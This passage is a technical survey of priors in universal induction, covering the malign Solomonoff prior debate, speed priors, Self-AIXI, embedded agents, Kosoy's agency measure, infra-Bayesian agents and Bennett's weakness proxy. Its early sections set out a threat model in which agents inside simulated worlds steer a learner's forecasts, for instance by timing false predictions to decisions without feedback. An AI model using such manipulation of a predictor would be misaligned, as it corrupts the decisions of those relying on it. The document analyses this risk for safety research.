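The regret bound provides a better reply. John Wentworth points out in a review of Xu's post that Solomonoff's prior eventually predicts as well as any program in every computable world, so agents who keep making false forecasts lose their influence. In the example above, the true hypothesis has 800 digits, so a learner in a deterministic world makes at most 800 errors in total. Christiano replied that the agents could wait for decisions on which the learner gets no feedback, or from which it can't recover. A dogmatic prior can trap AIXI because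 of the same gap between prediction and action. Wentworth also notes that the guarantee doesn't cover a world that contains a Solomonoff learner or reacts to one, because such a world is not computable.

In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, an exchange with Christiano, Michael Cohen disputed the fourth step. The agents can study their physics, but they can't observe which part of their world the program reads. If there are 80 output instructions, each with three equally likely settings, the agents face 3^80 possibilities, and intelligence doesn't help them guess. Christiano replied that they don't need to guess correctly. They can write the same message in many places at once, and it only has to be easier for a short program to find than the output of an ordinary camera, which nobody designed for that purpose. His reply seems right about the comparison, but it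 doesn't show that the savings are large enough to offset everything else the scenario requires.

The agents must also understand a learner that has far more computing power than any program in its prior. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the argument works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. A respondent thought such differences were common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

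In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) came to accept that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. Solomonoff's prior doesn't take into account that the learner is part of the world, so it may assign a low probability to the data coming from a sensor on a robot rather than from the inside of a star. This is less improbable given a world whose inhabitants care only about decision makers. But Wyeth lists many conditions that such a world must meet. It must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other worlds. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice. Christiano also thinks the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases.

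The argument therefore shows only that the rival could outweigh the truth. Whether it does depends on the difference between two description lengths, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

### Whether a time penalty helps

Simulating a world until its inhabitants evolve, study physics and imitate other worlds would take an enormous number of steps, so Xu suggests that a speed prior might favor other programs. But if the penalty is logarithmic in running time, even 10^120 steps add only about 400 bits. By comparison, Xu estimates that the programs left after conditioning on a realistic body of evidence would be at least a million bytes long.

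The time penalty also applies to the true hypothesis if it simulates our whole universe. Suppose it takes 10^120 steps and the rival takes a million times as many. The rival's penalty is then 20 bits larger, which reduces its advantage in the earlier example from 50 bits to 30. Under S_Fast, the 50-digit difference in length counts double, so the rival would still be 80 bits ahead.

A speed prior does more to help shortcuts, which predict the data without simulating a universe. A shortcut that takes 10^20 steps can be about 330 digits longer than the true hypothesis and still match its weight under S_Kt. A fixed limit on running time would exclude all simulations of universes. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter objected that this would usually exclude our universe, so the remaining hypotheses would no longer correspond to scientific theories. Another replied that most of science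 already consists of efficient approximations.

However, shortcuts might have the same problem. Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that a fast program can run other programs that are not as fast as possible. For example, a program might search for a neural network and then use it to classify images. Searching for a fast network could take longer than accepting a slower one, so the fastest program overall may do some computation that isn't used for the task and could serve another goal.

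In her review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that a speed prior doesn't remove the threat, because a learner can reason about possible simulators without simulating them. She thinks the problem affects any sufficiently powerful learner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. If she is right, a time penalty at best removes the most literal version of the argument. The penalty in S_Kt and S_Fast is only logarithmic, and may be too small to do even that.

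### Slow sources and the choice of machine

A time penalty also makes a learner worse at recognizing sources that are slow to compute. Suppose a 20-digit program takes 4^n steps to calculate the nth digit of a sequence that otherwise looks random. Thirty digits take about 1.5 × 10^18 steps, which is within reach of a large supercomputer. S_Kt gives this program a weight of about 2^(−80). The fair-coin hypothesis, which copies the 30 digits from the input using a 10-digit instruction and one step per digit, has a weight of about 2^(−45). The odds are therefore about 2^35 to 1 in favor of the coin, whereas under Solomonoff's prior they are 2^20 to 1 in favor of the true program. More data make the error worse, because each new digit divides the true program's weight by four and the coin's by only about two.

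Schmidhuber's postulate implies that such sources are improbable. That may be true of our world, but it is a stronger assumption about nature than computability.

The penalty also depends on the universal machine, since machines differ in how many steps they need. Filan and colleagues assume that one machine can simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. If the slowdown squares the running time, a program that took 2^40 steps now takes 2^80, which adds 40 bits to its penalty, while one that took 2^10 steps gets only 10 more bits. Changing machines therefore doesn't shift the penalty by a constant, as it does for program length, and the shift can grow as the data accumulate.

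Neth's dilemma was that defenders of Solomonoff's prior can't rely on both convergence between machines and computable approximations. S_Kt provides a limited version of both. If two machines can simulate each other with at most a polynomial slowdown, then the sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time are the same on both. Learners using S_Kt on the two machines therefore both learn every such source, and the average difference between their forecasts shrinks to zero. There is no such guarantee for sources whose probabilities take longer to estimate.

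## Priors over policies and over partial descriptions of the environment

Speed priors change how much weight each program gets, but they still assign weight to complete hypotheses about the source of the data. An agent can also assign prior weights to policies, including its own, or to descriptions that leave part of the environment unspecified. In either case, the preference for short descriptions may disappear, or it may apply to the policies or partial descriptions instead.

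### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI has a prior over environments but none over its own behavior. It assumes that it will act optimally at every later step, and working out what that would earn means searching through all possible futures. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace most of this search with learning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own actions:

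ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

Here π(a | h) is the probability that policy π takes action a after history h. The weights ω(π | h) start from a prior over policies, and the agent updates them by Bayes's theorem after each of its own actions.

Self-AIXI then chooses its next action by this rule:

Self-AIXI = the action a that maximizes Σ ω(π | h) · w(ν | h) · Q(π, ν, h, a)

The sum runs over all pairs of a policy π and an environment ν. Q(π, ν, h, a) is the value of taking a now in ν and following π from then on. The agent therefore optimizes only its next action and relies on its self-predictions after that. The agent estimates that the chosen action is at least as good as the predicted behavior. The action then becomes data for the policy mixture, so later predictions reflect the improvement.

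Catt and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, Self-AIXI ends up doing as well as AIXI by AIXI's own standard:

E[ V(AIXI, ξ, h) − V(Self-AIXI, ξ, h) ] → 0

The average E is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in the true environment. One assumption is that the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The agent's predictions of its own actions then converge to its actual behavior, just as AIXI's forecasts converge along the policy it follows. Once the agent predicts itself correctly, it gains almost nothing by changing only its next action. If that were true in every situation, the policy would be optimal.

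However, the agent gets no data about what it would do in situations it never reaches. In an invented example, the agent is in a hall that gives a reward of 0.4 a day. It could instead enter a room, which gives no reward on the day of entry and then 1 on every day that the agent presses a button. With γ = 0.9, staying in the hall forever is worth 0.4, while entering and then always pressing is worth 0.9. The agent's mixture contains two policies, which both stay in the hall. In the room, one would always press the button and the other never would, and their weights are 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. Self-AIXI estimates that entering is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it stays. It would press the button if it were in the room, so its own policy is the one with weight 0.3. But the weights never change, because both policies predict every action it takes in the hall.

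The second assumption excludes such cases. It concerns the shortfall of the mixture's value from the best attainable value. On average, the shortfall after the worst available action must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the actions the agent takes. In the example, the shortfall is 0.7 in the room and 0.5 in the hall, and the ratio of 1.4 exceeds the limit of 1.11 for γ = 0.9. Catt and colleagues call the condition "sensible off-policy" and conjecture that Self-AIXI meets it except in some exotic classes of environments. But the environment in the example is not exotic, and the condition fails there because of the prior over policies, so the conjecture probably needs a restriction on that prior as well.

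Finding a class that contains Self-AIXI's own policy is also hard. The agent computes its actions from two mixtures, and a mixture is generally harder to compute than its members, as Putnam's argument showed for predictors. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) says only that the earlier results "suggest" convergence. It states theorems of its own that use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the device. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some borderline questions at random.

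Catt and colleagues also ran a small experiment with the approximation of AIXI that uses context trees and Monte Carlo tree search. When simulating the later part of a possible future, the standard version picks random actions, while the self-predicting version picks the actions predicted by a context tree trained on its own earlier choices. Over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps in a maze, the self-predicting version earned an average reward of 1.08 per step, against −1.0 for the standard version. It also did better in two other problems, but the two versions did not differ significantly in simplified poker or rock-paper-scissors. Each problem was run only once, so luck could explain part of the gap.

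Self-AIXI keeps the preference for short descriptions. Catt and colleagues call a simplicity prior an ideal choice for the environments and apply the same reasoning to the policies, so the agent has two priors where AIXI had one. The convergence proof uses only positive weights and the off-policy condition, not the preference for short policies. Because the theorem measures success by value under ξ, a dogmatic prior over environments misleads Self-AIXI just as it does AIXI.

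### Hypotheses that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* merges the agent's beliefs about itself with its beliefs about the environment, which Self-AIXI keeps separate. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate its actions and percepts together, and a Solomonoff prior gives shorter programs more weight. The agent predicts both actions and percepts with one mixture of these programs, so its own actions can count as evidence about the rest of the world.

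This matters most when the world contains similar agents. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If an agent believes that the other will make the same choice with probability p, whatever that choice is, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5 − 4p, so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7. An agent that treats its own choice as independent of the other's always defects, because defecting earns more against either choice.

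*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a Solomonoff prior over universes always makes an agent's policy and its environment informative about each other. This is because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Suppose each agent's program takes 1,000 bits and the instruction "use the same program again" takes 20. Given its own program, an agent then assigns a weight of about 2^(−20) to the other being a copy, compared with about 2^(−1000) if it treated the two programs as unrelated.

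A chance of one in a million is far below 5/7, so the prior by itself doesn't lead to cooperation here. But it makes similarity much easier to learn. The odds that the other agent is a copy double each time it makes the choice a copy would make, if the rival hypotheses gave that choice a probability of one half. After 40 such matches, the odds are about a million to one in favor of a copy.

The paper's main theorem about behavior is that several such agents, playing together, converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", where each agent's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices correlate with those of others. The theorem requires the true universe to be among each agent's hypotheses. The paper uses reflective oracles to meet this requirement for a class that includes all computable universes. The agents' predictions of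 what will happen then converge to the truth, but their beliefs about what would have happened after other actions may stay wrong, a weakness AIXI shares. For example, two agents that always defect may never learn that if one had cooperated, the other would have too.

In Solomonoff induction, the preference for short programs mainly affects how fast the predictor learns. For an embedded agent, it also determines how strongly the agent takes its own choices as evidence about others, which can change what the agent does. The strength of this evidence depends on the universal machine. If "use the same program again" takes 200 digits, the copy starts with a weight of 2^(−200), and the agent needs 180 more matches to reach the same odds.

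### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

Vanessa Kosoy uses a prior over policies for a different purpose, as a standard of comparison. A policy that pursues a goal well should be hard to equal by chance. *PreDCA*, an account of Kosoy's proposal for an AI that infers its user's goals, includes a measure of this kind. For a policy π and a goal U, which assigns a score to each possible history, it is

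g(π | U) = −log₂ P(a policy drawn from the simplicity prior scores at least as well on U as π does)

A policy scores 10 bits if a policy drawn at random from the prior has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing at least as well, and 1 bit if that chance is one half. The score is limited because the draw can produce the policy itself. If the policy's shortest program has 30 binary digits, the prior gives it a weight of at least 2^(−30), so it can't score more than 30 bits.

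The measure needs a goal, and for every policy there is some goal that the policy achieves perfectly. For example, one can give full marks for doing exactly what the policy does and nothing otherwise. By that standard, a falling rock would be superb at falling. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, deals with this by charging for the description of the goal:

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

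M is a universal machine whose Solomonoff prior represents the agent's beliefs. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π on the goal U, given those beliefs. The measure is therefore the length of the shortest such policy minus the length needed to state the goal and the beliefs.

Suppose a policy takes 5,000 bits to describe. If it serves a goal under certain beliefs, the goal and beliefs together take 200 bits, and no policy shorter than 3,000 bits does as well, then it scores at least 3,000 − 200 = 2,800 bits. If the goal is instead the contrived one of acting exactly like the policy, the goal and the shortest equally good policy each take about 5,000 bits, so the difference is close to zero.

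According to Kosoy, AIXI has an infinite score, and a computable policy can't score much more than its own description length. She therefore suggests reading the score as the number of digits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Changing the universal machine used to measure description lengths changes the score by at most a constant. This improves on the Legg-Hutter score, which can be close to its maximum for a policy that does nothing if the machine is chosen suitably. A dogmatic prior that makes some policy look good has to include a description of that policy, and Kosoy's measure counts the length of that description against the score. But the constant can still be large, so a score of 10 bits means little by itself.

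Kosoy also considers variants that draw policies from a Solomonoff prior instead of looking for the shortest one, and leaves open whether all the versions roughly agree. A prior can favor a kind of policy that has no short program if many programs of moderate length produce equally good policies.

A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised a more serious problem. A very capable policy may have a short description, because an explicit search procedure is short. Take a computable approximation of AIXI with a parameter n that controls how much computation it does. Some values of n that are far too large to write out still have short descriptions, because a fast-growing function such as the Ackermann function produces them from small inputs. By the reader's heuristic argument, the policy's score is only about twice the length of the search procedure plus the few digits that specify n.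 Kosoy replied that she regards this version as a toy model for that reason, and that a realistic one should penalize computation as well as length. A policy that is very capable only because it searches for longer than the age of the universe would then count as complex.

The measure would be more useful if it also identified the goal. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI behaves identically for two computable goals, the goals must be essentially equivalent. Readers found counterexamples, and she agreed that the conjecture is false as stated. Changing a goal's scores for the outcomes of an action the agent never takes can leave the agent's behavior unchanged.

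Kosoy's measure still relies on simplicity, using description length to rank policies and to decide which goals and beliefs count as contrived. But description length now helps determine whether a goal best explains the agent's behavior, rather than what the agent should expect.

### A world larger than the agent

Most guarantees for learning agents assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. An agent that is part of the world usually can't meet this condition, because a complete description of the world would include the agent and everything it stores, including the description itself. AIXI avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable and stands outside its environment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) adds that the world contains other systems at least as complex as the agent,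 so no hypothesis class that an agent could work with will contain a complete description of the world.

Bayesian updating doesn't reveal when all of a learner's hypotheses are false. Suppose a learner considers only two biases for a coin, 30% heads and 80% heads, and the coin is fair. A head followed by a tail has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the second. After 50 heads and 50 tails, a learner that started with equal weights favors the 30% bias by about 800,000 to 1. It would then pay almost 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 on tails, although the bet is worth only 50 cents.

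Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and collaborators began publishing in 2020, replaces complete hypotheses with partial ones, each represented as a set of probability distributions. For example, the hypothesis "a bus comes at least once an hour" is the set of all distributions over traffic, weather and drivers in which that statement holds. A short statement like this can be true even in a world far too large for anyone to describe fully.

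The agent doesn't spread weights over the distributions inside the set. It judges each policy by its expected reward under the least favorable one and chooses the policy for which this is highest:

choose the π that maximizes min E[reward | π, μ], with the minimum over all μ in the set

Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight.

Aryal and colleagues use an example with two slot machines. On each pull, the first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change between pulls, and an opponent may choose them. In the worst case, the first machine pays 0.3 on average and the second pays 0.4. The agent therefore always pulls the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 as long as the intervals are correct.

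The rule can also recommend choosing at random, which is never necessary when maximizing expected reward under a single distribution. If a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two doors and the partial hypothesis allows either, opening a particular door has a worst-case value of 0, but choosing a door at random has an expected value of 0.5 wherever the prize is.

### Updating a set of distributions

The obvious way to learn from an observation is to update each distribution in the set by Bayes's theorem and then look for the worst case again. This can make the agent abandon a plan that it had good reason to adopt. Suppose a light shows red or green with equal probability. After green the agent has nothing to decide, and after red it can bet or pass. The partial hypothesis allows two distributions, with these invented rewards:

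| | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 0 |
| Red, and the agent bets | 0 | 1 |
| Red, and the agent passes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Plan to bet on red, average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plan to pass on red, average | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Before the light comes on, betting has a worst-case value of 0.5 and passing 0.2, so the agent plans to bet. If it sees red and then ignores the green case, the worst-case value is 0 for betting and 0.4 for passing, so it abandons its plan and passes, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

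Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by keeping two extra numbers for each distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. It evaluates a plan as

λ · E[reward under μ] + b

After an observation, λ shrinks in proportion to the probability of what the agent saw, and the expected reward under μ from the outcomes now ruled out is added to b. After red, λ is 0.5 for both distributions, while b is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for A and 0 for B. Betting is then worth 0.5 under both, and passing is worth 0.7 under A and 0.2 under B, as before, so the agent bets. If the set contains only one distribution, b is the same for every choice, so it can't affect the decision, and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

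### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. They began by checking that it behaves like a Bayesian agent when its set contains a single distribution. The two agents' results were identical in four problems with two slot machines.

Aryal and colleagues then tested payoff intervals of 0.3 to 0.7 for the first machine and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination. An agent that is sure the machines pay 0.7 and 0.4 pulls the first, and if they really pay 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 per pull compared with the best choice. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls the second machine and loses at most 0.3 per pull, which happens when the true values are 0.7 and 0.4. The comparison is rather unfair to Bayesians because, as Aryal and colleagues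 acknowledge, an agent with a uniform prior over the allowed values would also choose the second machine.

In the most informative experiment, the agent chooses between two machines. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 machine is a trap, with a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. In a "safe" world, it carries no such risk. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which machine is which, but no prior over whether the world is risky. Each Bayesian agent assigns a probability to the world being risky, and some of these probabilities are badly wrong. Regret in the table is the expected loss compared with an agent that knows the true world.

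| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When nearly all worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior. It does better than an agent that puts the probability of a risky world at 1% when it is really 99%. A Bayesian agent doesn't need an accurate prior to be cautious, however. The reported regrets imply that pulling the better-paying machine when it is trapped adds about 9.6 to regret on average, while avoiding it in a safe world adds 0.4. Ignoring what the agent might learn from a pull, the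 machine is therefore worth pulling only if the probability of a risky world is below 4%, so any Bayesian agent that starts with a higher probability will also be cautious.

Another test used Newcomb's problem. The agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds 1 dollar. The opaque box holds 10 dollars if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. A partial hypothesis can cover such cases because its set of distributions may depend on the agent's policy. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which maximizes its average reward. But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment tests the decision rule and involves no learning.

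### The cost of caution

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse machine in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the agent must have chosen that machine 99 times. It learned which machine gave more reward and then avoided it, because that machine would be the trapped one in a risky world. As a result, it collected no evidence that the world was safe. AIXI with a dogmatic prior gets stuck in a similar way, but the infra-Bayesian agent's pessimism comes from its decision rule and not from a large weight on a punishing environment.

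Whether this is a fault depends on the stakes and on what the agent knows. A person who finds an unlabeled bottle in a laboratory doesn't need a probability of poison to leave it alone. But someone who badly needs water and has good evidence that 99% of bottles contain it would want to use that evidence. An agent following the worst-case rule uses the evidence only if it changes which distributions are in the set, or if the agent puts ordinary weights on the two kinds of world.

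The rule is also sensitive to the least favorable distribution in the set, however implausible. If the second slot machine's interval ran from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of 0.4 to 0.8, its worst case would fall below the first machine's, and the agent would switch. If the set allows every distribution, all policies have the same worst case and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. If the set is too narrow, it may exclude the true distribution, and the reward guarantee no longer holds. Requiring some set to contain the true distribution is weaker than requiring some hypothesis to be exactly true, but someone still has to choose which distributions to include.

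### The cost of computation

A set can contain infinitely many distributions, but the agent doesn't have to store them all. The update rule maps straight lines to straight lines, so Aryal and colleagues store only the corner points that can affect the worst case. For two slot machines with independent intervals, the set is a rectangle with four corners. For 20 machines, the corresponding shape has about a million corners. Sometimes one can find the worst case without listing the corners, as in a single pull of one machine, but this may not be possible when the set has more complicated constraints.

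The existing program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, no changing state and few hypotheses, and it considers only a finite list of candidate policies. Aryal and colleagues say that extending the method to large hypothesis classes or continuous states remains an open problem. They add that their regret bounds grow in proportion to time, so the bounds don't show that the agent's average loss shrinks as it learns.

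A few extra bits of description can also seriously slow an agent's learning, though they would barely affect a predictor. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which extends the approach to agents that are part of the physical world, gives the example of an agent that must guess a password and can try as often as it likes. A six-digit password takes about 20 bits to describe, but finding it can take a million attempts. Each further digit adds about 3.3 bits to the description and multiplies the number of attempts by ten. For Thompson sampling on slot machines, a known bound on the time needed grows as the square of the prior's uncertainty in bits.

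### The prior over sets

An agent with one partial hypothesis can't learn which constraints hold in its world, so it needs several. It can combine them in two ways. If it takes the union of the sets, it needs no weights, but the worst case then covers every distribution in any of them. If it keeps the sets apart and gives them prior weights w_i, it values an action by the weighted sum of the worst cases:

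value of a = Σ w_i · (worst-case value of a under the i-th partial hypothesis)

The weights can change which machine the agent pulls, as in this invented example. Hypothesis H₁ has the intervals from before, 0.3 to 0.7 for the first machine and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. H₂ has intervals of 0.6 to 0.9 for the first and 0.1 to 0.8 for the second. If H₁ has weight 0.9, the first machine is worth 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33 and the second is worth 0.37, so the agent pulls the second. If H₁ has weight 0.8, the values are 0.36 and 0.34, so it pulls the first.

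An agent that uses partial hypotheses therefore still needs a prior over them. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* predicts that some form of AIXI's simplicity prior will carry over. A reply in the discussion of that work suggests a simplicity prior over the partial hypotheses, but calls finding the ultimate prior for general intelligence a big open problem.

Partial hypotheses change what a simplicity prior favors. A Solomonoff learner's hypotheses must describe everything in its data, even if they treat part of it as coin tosses. An infra-Bayesian learner can use a hypothesis such as "a bus comes at least once an hour" and leave out the weather. Because such a hypothesis describes only the regularity the learner uses, it can be useful and still be much shorter than any complete description of the same world. Its length, and therefore its prior weight, still depends on the description language.

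Kosoy discusses a related difficulty in her proposal for an AI that infers its user's goals, which is that the AI's prior might differ from the user's. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that this difference should be comparable to the difference between two universal machines. The difference would not matter if the AI could learn everything it needed from experience. But the real world contains traps, and Kosoy concedes that the choice of prior therefore matters, though "perhaps not critically".

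## Weakness as a replacement for simplicity

Even for partial hypotheses, the leading candidate for a prior is a preference for short ones. Bennett proposes to drop length and rely instead on his razor, that explanations should be no more specific than necessary. Among the rules that fit the data, his learner picks the one that excludes the fewest possibilities, however long it is.

### Form and function

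Bennett begins by observing that a rule's length depends on its form, while how well it generalises depends on its function. Suppose a thermostat turns on the heating whenever the temperature falls below 18 degrees. An engineer could write this rule in Python or in machine code, and the two programs would have very different lengths but heat the room identically. Translating the rule doesn't change what it does, so it doesn't change whether the rule works on a new day. If short rules nevertheless tend to generalise well, there must be some reason for the link, and Bennett proposes that weakness explains it.

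Bennett finds support for this view in results about AIXI. Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of universal machine can trap an agent, though it causes a predictor to make only a constant number of extra errors. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2024) attributes this problem to a wider mistake. Descartes held that mind and body are different substances that interact through the pineal gland. Bennett thinks AI researchers repeat this dualism when they treat software as a mind and hardware as its body.

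He writes an agent's success as

f₃(f₂(f₁))

Here f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it, such as a computer, and f₃ is the environment, including the people who decide whether the agent has succeeded. What f₁ achieves depends on f₂, so Bennett concludes that no claim about the performance of f₁ alone can be objective. For example, if a technician swaps the cables to a robot's left and right motors, a program that steered the robot towards its charger will now steer it away, even though the program and its length haven't changed.

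This is a fair point about robots, but it differs from what Leike and Hutter proved. In their results, the universal machine fixes the agent's prior rather than carrying out its actions, so a different machine gives an agent with different beliefs. Bennett warns that his notation is loose here. The swapped cables show that good software can fail in the wrong body, but this would be just as true of software that preferred weak hypotheses, so only the result about priors counts against choosing hypotheses by length.

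Bennett's remedy is to describe the whole system at once. He follows enactivism, the view that mind, body and environment can't be separated. On this view, someone who works out a sum on paper does part of the thinking with the pen and paper. Bennett's formalism therefore starts from states of the environment and has no separate program to interpret.

### Facts, statements and tasks

In this formalism, a fact is the set of states in which it holds. For example, "it is raining" is the set of all rainy states. A vocabulary is a finite set of facts, and it represents a body. Bennett's example is the set of all facts about one particular computer.

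A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that hold together in at least one state. "Raining" and "windy" can form a statement, but "raining" and "not raining" can't. The length of a statement is the number of facts in it. A completion of a statement x is any statement that contains all of x, including x itself, and the weakness of x is the number of its completions:

weakness(x) = number of statements y such that x ⊆ y

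Adding a fact to a statement never increases its weakness, because every completion of the longer statement also completes the shorter one. A longer statement can therefore be weaker than a shorter one only if it doesn't contain the shorter one.

A task consists of a set of inputs and a set O of correct outputs. Every output is a completion of an input. In Bennett's chess example, an input is a position on the board, an output is a sequence of moves that starts there, and the correct outputs are the sequences in which a particular player wins.

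A policy is a statement that limits how inputs may be completed. It is correct if

(completions of the inputs) ∩ (completions of the policy) = O

A correct policy therefore permits exactly the outputs in O for the task's own inputs. Two correct policies can differ only in what they permit for other inputs, which the definition does not limit.

The learner sees only part of a task. Bennett calls this part a child task, and it contains some of the inputs and some of the correct outputs of a larger parent task. The learner finds policies that are correct for the child task and chooses among them using a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the ability to generalise. It chooses the policy with the most completions if the proxy is weakness, or the one with the fewest facts if the proxy is description length. The learner succeeds if the chosen policy is also correct for the parent task.

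Bennett judges a proxy by how few examples it needs. Accuracy with unlimited data would be a poor test, because even a lookup table is accurate once it has stored every case.

### A worked example

Bennett illustrates the conflict between the two proxies with a vocabulary of eleven facts, which he labels with letters. He lists six statements, each completely describing a possible state. The inputs are {a, b} and {e, b}. The last three columns of the table show which complete statements each policy permits.

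| Complete statement | Input it completes | Correct output? | {z} | {j, k} | {j} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d, j, k, z} | {a, b} | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {e, b, c, d, k} | {e, b} | No | No | No | No |
| {e, b, g, d, j, k, z} | {e, b} | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {a, f, c, d, j} | None | – | No | No | Yes |
| {a, f, c, h, j, k} | None | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| {e, f, g, h, j, k} | None | – | No | Yes | Yes |
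| Weakness | | | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Bennett compares {z} with {j, k}. Both permit the two correct outputs and exclude the incorrect one. {z} has length 1 and weakness 2, while {j, k} has length 2 and weakness 4. Minimizing description length therefore selects {z}, while maximizing weakness selects {j, k}.

These numbers count only complete statements, as Bennett does. By his definition, partial statements such as {z} are statements too, since otherwise they could not serve as policies. But if they also counted as outputs, {a, b, z} would be an output that {z} permits and {j, k} does not, so the two policies could not both be correct for the same task and the example would not work.

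Bennett lists {z} and {j, k} as the only correct policies. A check of his definitions, which is not in his paper, shows that {j} alone is also correct. It has length 1 and weakness 5, so it is weaker than {j, k} and as short as {z}. A learner that maximised weakness would choose {j}, and so would also minimise length. The printed example therefore doesn't show that the weakest policy can be longer than necessary, although a learner that only minimised length might still choose {z}.

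Adding one more possible state repairs the example, though this repair isn't Bennett's either. Let {e, b, c, d, j} be a seventh complete statement, and let it be an incorrect output for {e, b}. It contains j, so {j} now permits a wrong answer and is no longer correct. It contains neither z nor k, so {z} and {j, k} keep their weakness and remain correct. Some longer policies, such as {b, z}, are correct too, but {z} is now the only correct policy of length 1 and {j, k} is the weakest correct policy, so the two proxies select different policies, as Bennett intended.

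The disagreement matters for new inputs. Suppose the larger task also contains the input {a, f}, which appears in two complete statements. {j, k} permits one of them, {a, f, c, h, j, k}, and {z} permits neither. If the permitted statement is the only correct answer, {j, k} generalises to the larger task and {z} fails. If the new input has no correct output, {z} is right and {j, k} is wrong. The case for weakness therefore depends on which larger tasks are likely, and Bennett's proof that weakness is the best proxy assumes that all tasks are equally likely.

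Bennett also defines the "utility of intelligence" for a task, which is how much weaker a correct policy can be than the task strictly requires:

utility = (weakness of the weakest correct policy) − (number of correct outputs)

In the repaired example this is 4 − 2 = 2. When it is zero, all correct policies are equally weak, so preferring weak ones makes no difference. Utility depends on the vocabulary as well as on the task, because a body that can't express a weak policy can't choose it.

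### Experiments with binary arithmetic

Bennett compared the two proxies on addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight binary digits, four for the input followed by four for the output. For instance, one can write 2 + 3 = 5 as 10110101, with two digits for each number being added and four for the answer. Of the 256 possible strings, 16 are correct for a given operation, one for each possible input.

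In each trial, the program chose one of the eight positions and deleted the digit there from all 16 correct strings. The task was to restore the missing digits. The program drew 4 to 14 of the 16 cases at random as examples. It then found a weakest policy and a shortest policy that were correct for the examples, and tested both on all 16 cases. Bennett ran 75 to 256 trials for each number of examples.

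He measured a rate and an extent. The rate is the share of trials in which the policy permitted all 16 correct strings as answers and no others. The extent is the average share of the 16 correct strings that the policy permitted. The table gives his results, with 95% margins of error for the rates. The ratios are calculated from the rates he printed.

| Operation | Examples | Rate, weakest | Rate, shortest | Ratio | Extent, weakest | Extent, shortest |
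|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | .11 ± .039 | .10 ± .037 | 1.1 | .75 | .48 |
| Addition | 10 | .27 ± .064 | .13 ± .048 | 2.1 | .91 | .69 |
| Addition | 14 | .68 ± .106 | .24 ± .097 | 2.8 | .98 | .91 |
| Multiplication | 6 | .05 ± .026 | .01 ± .011 | 5 | .74 | .58 |
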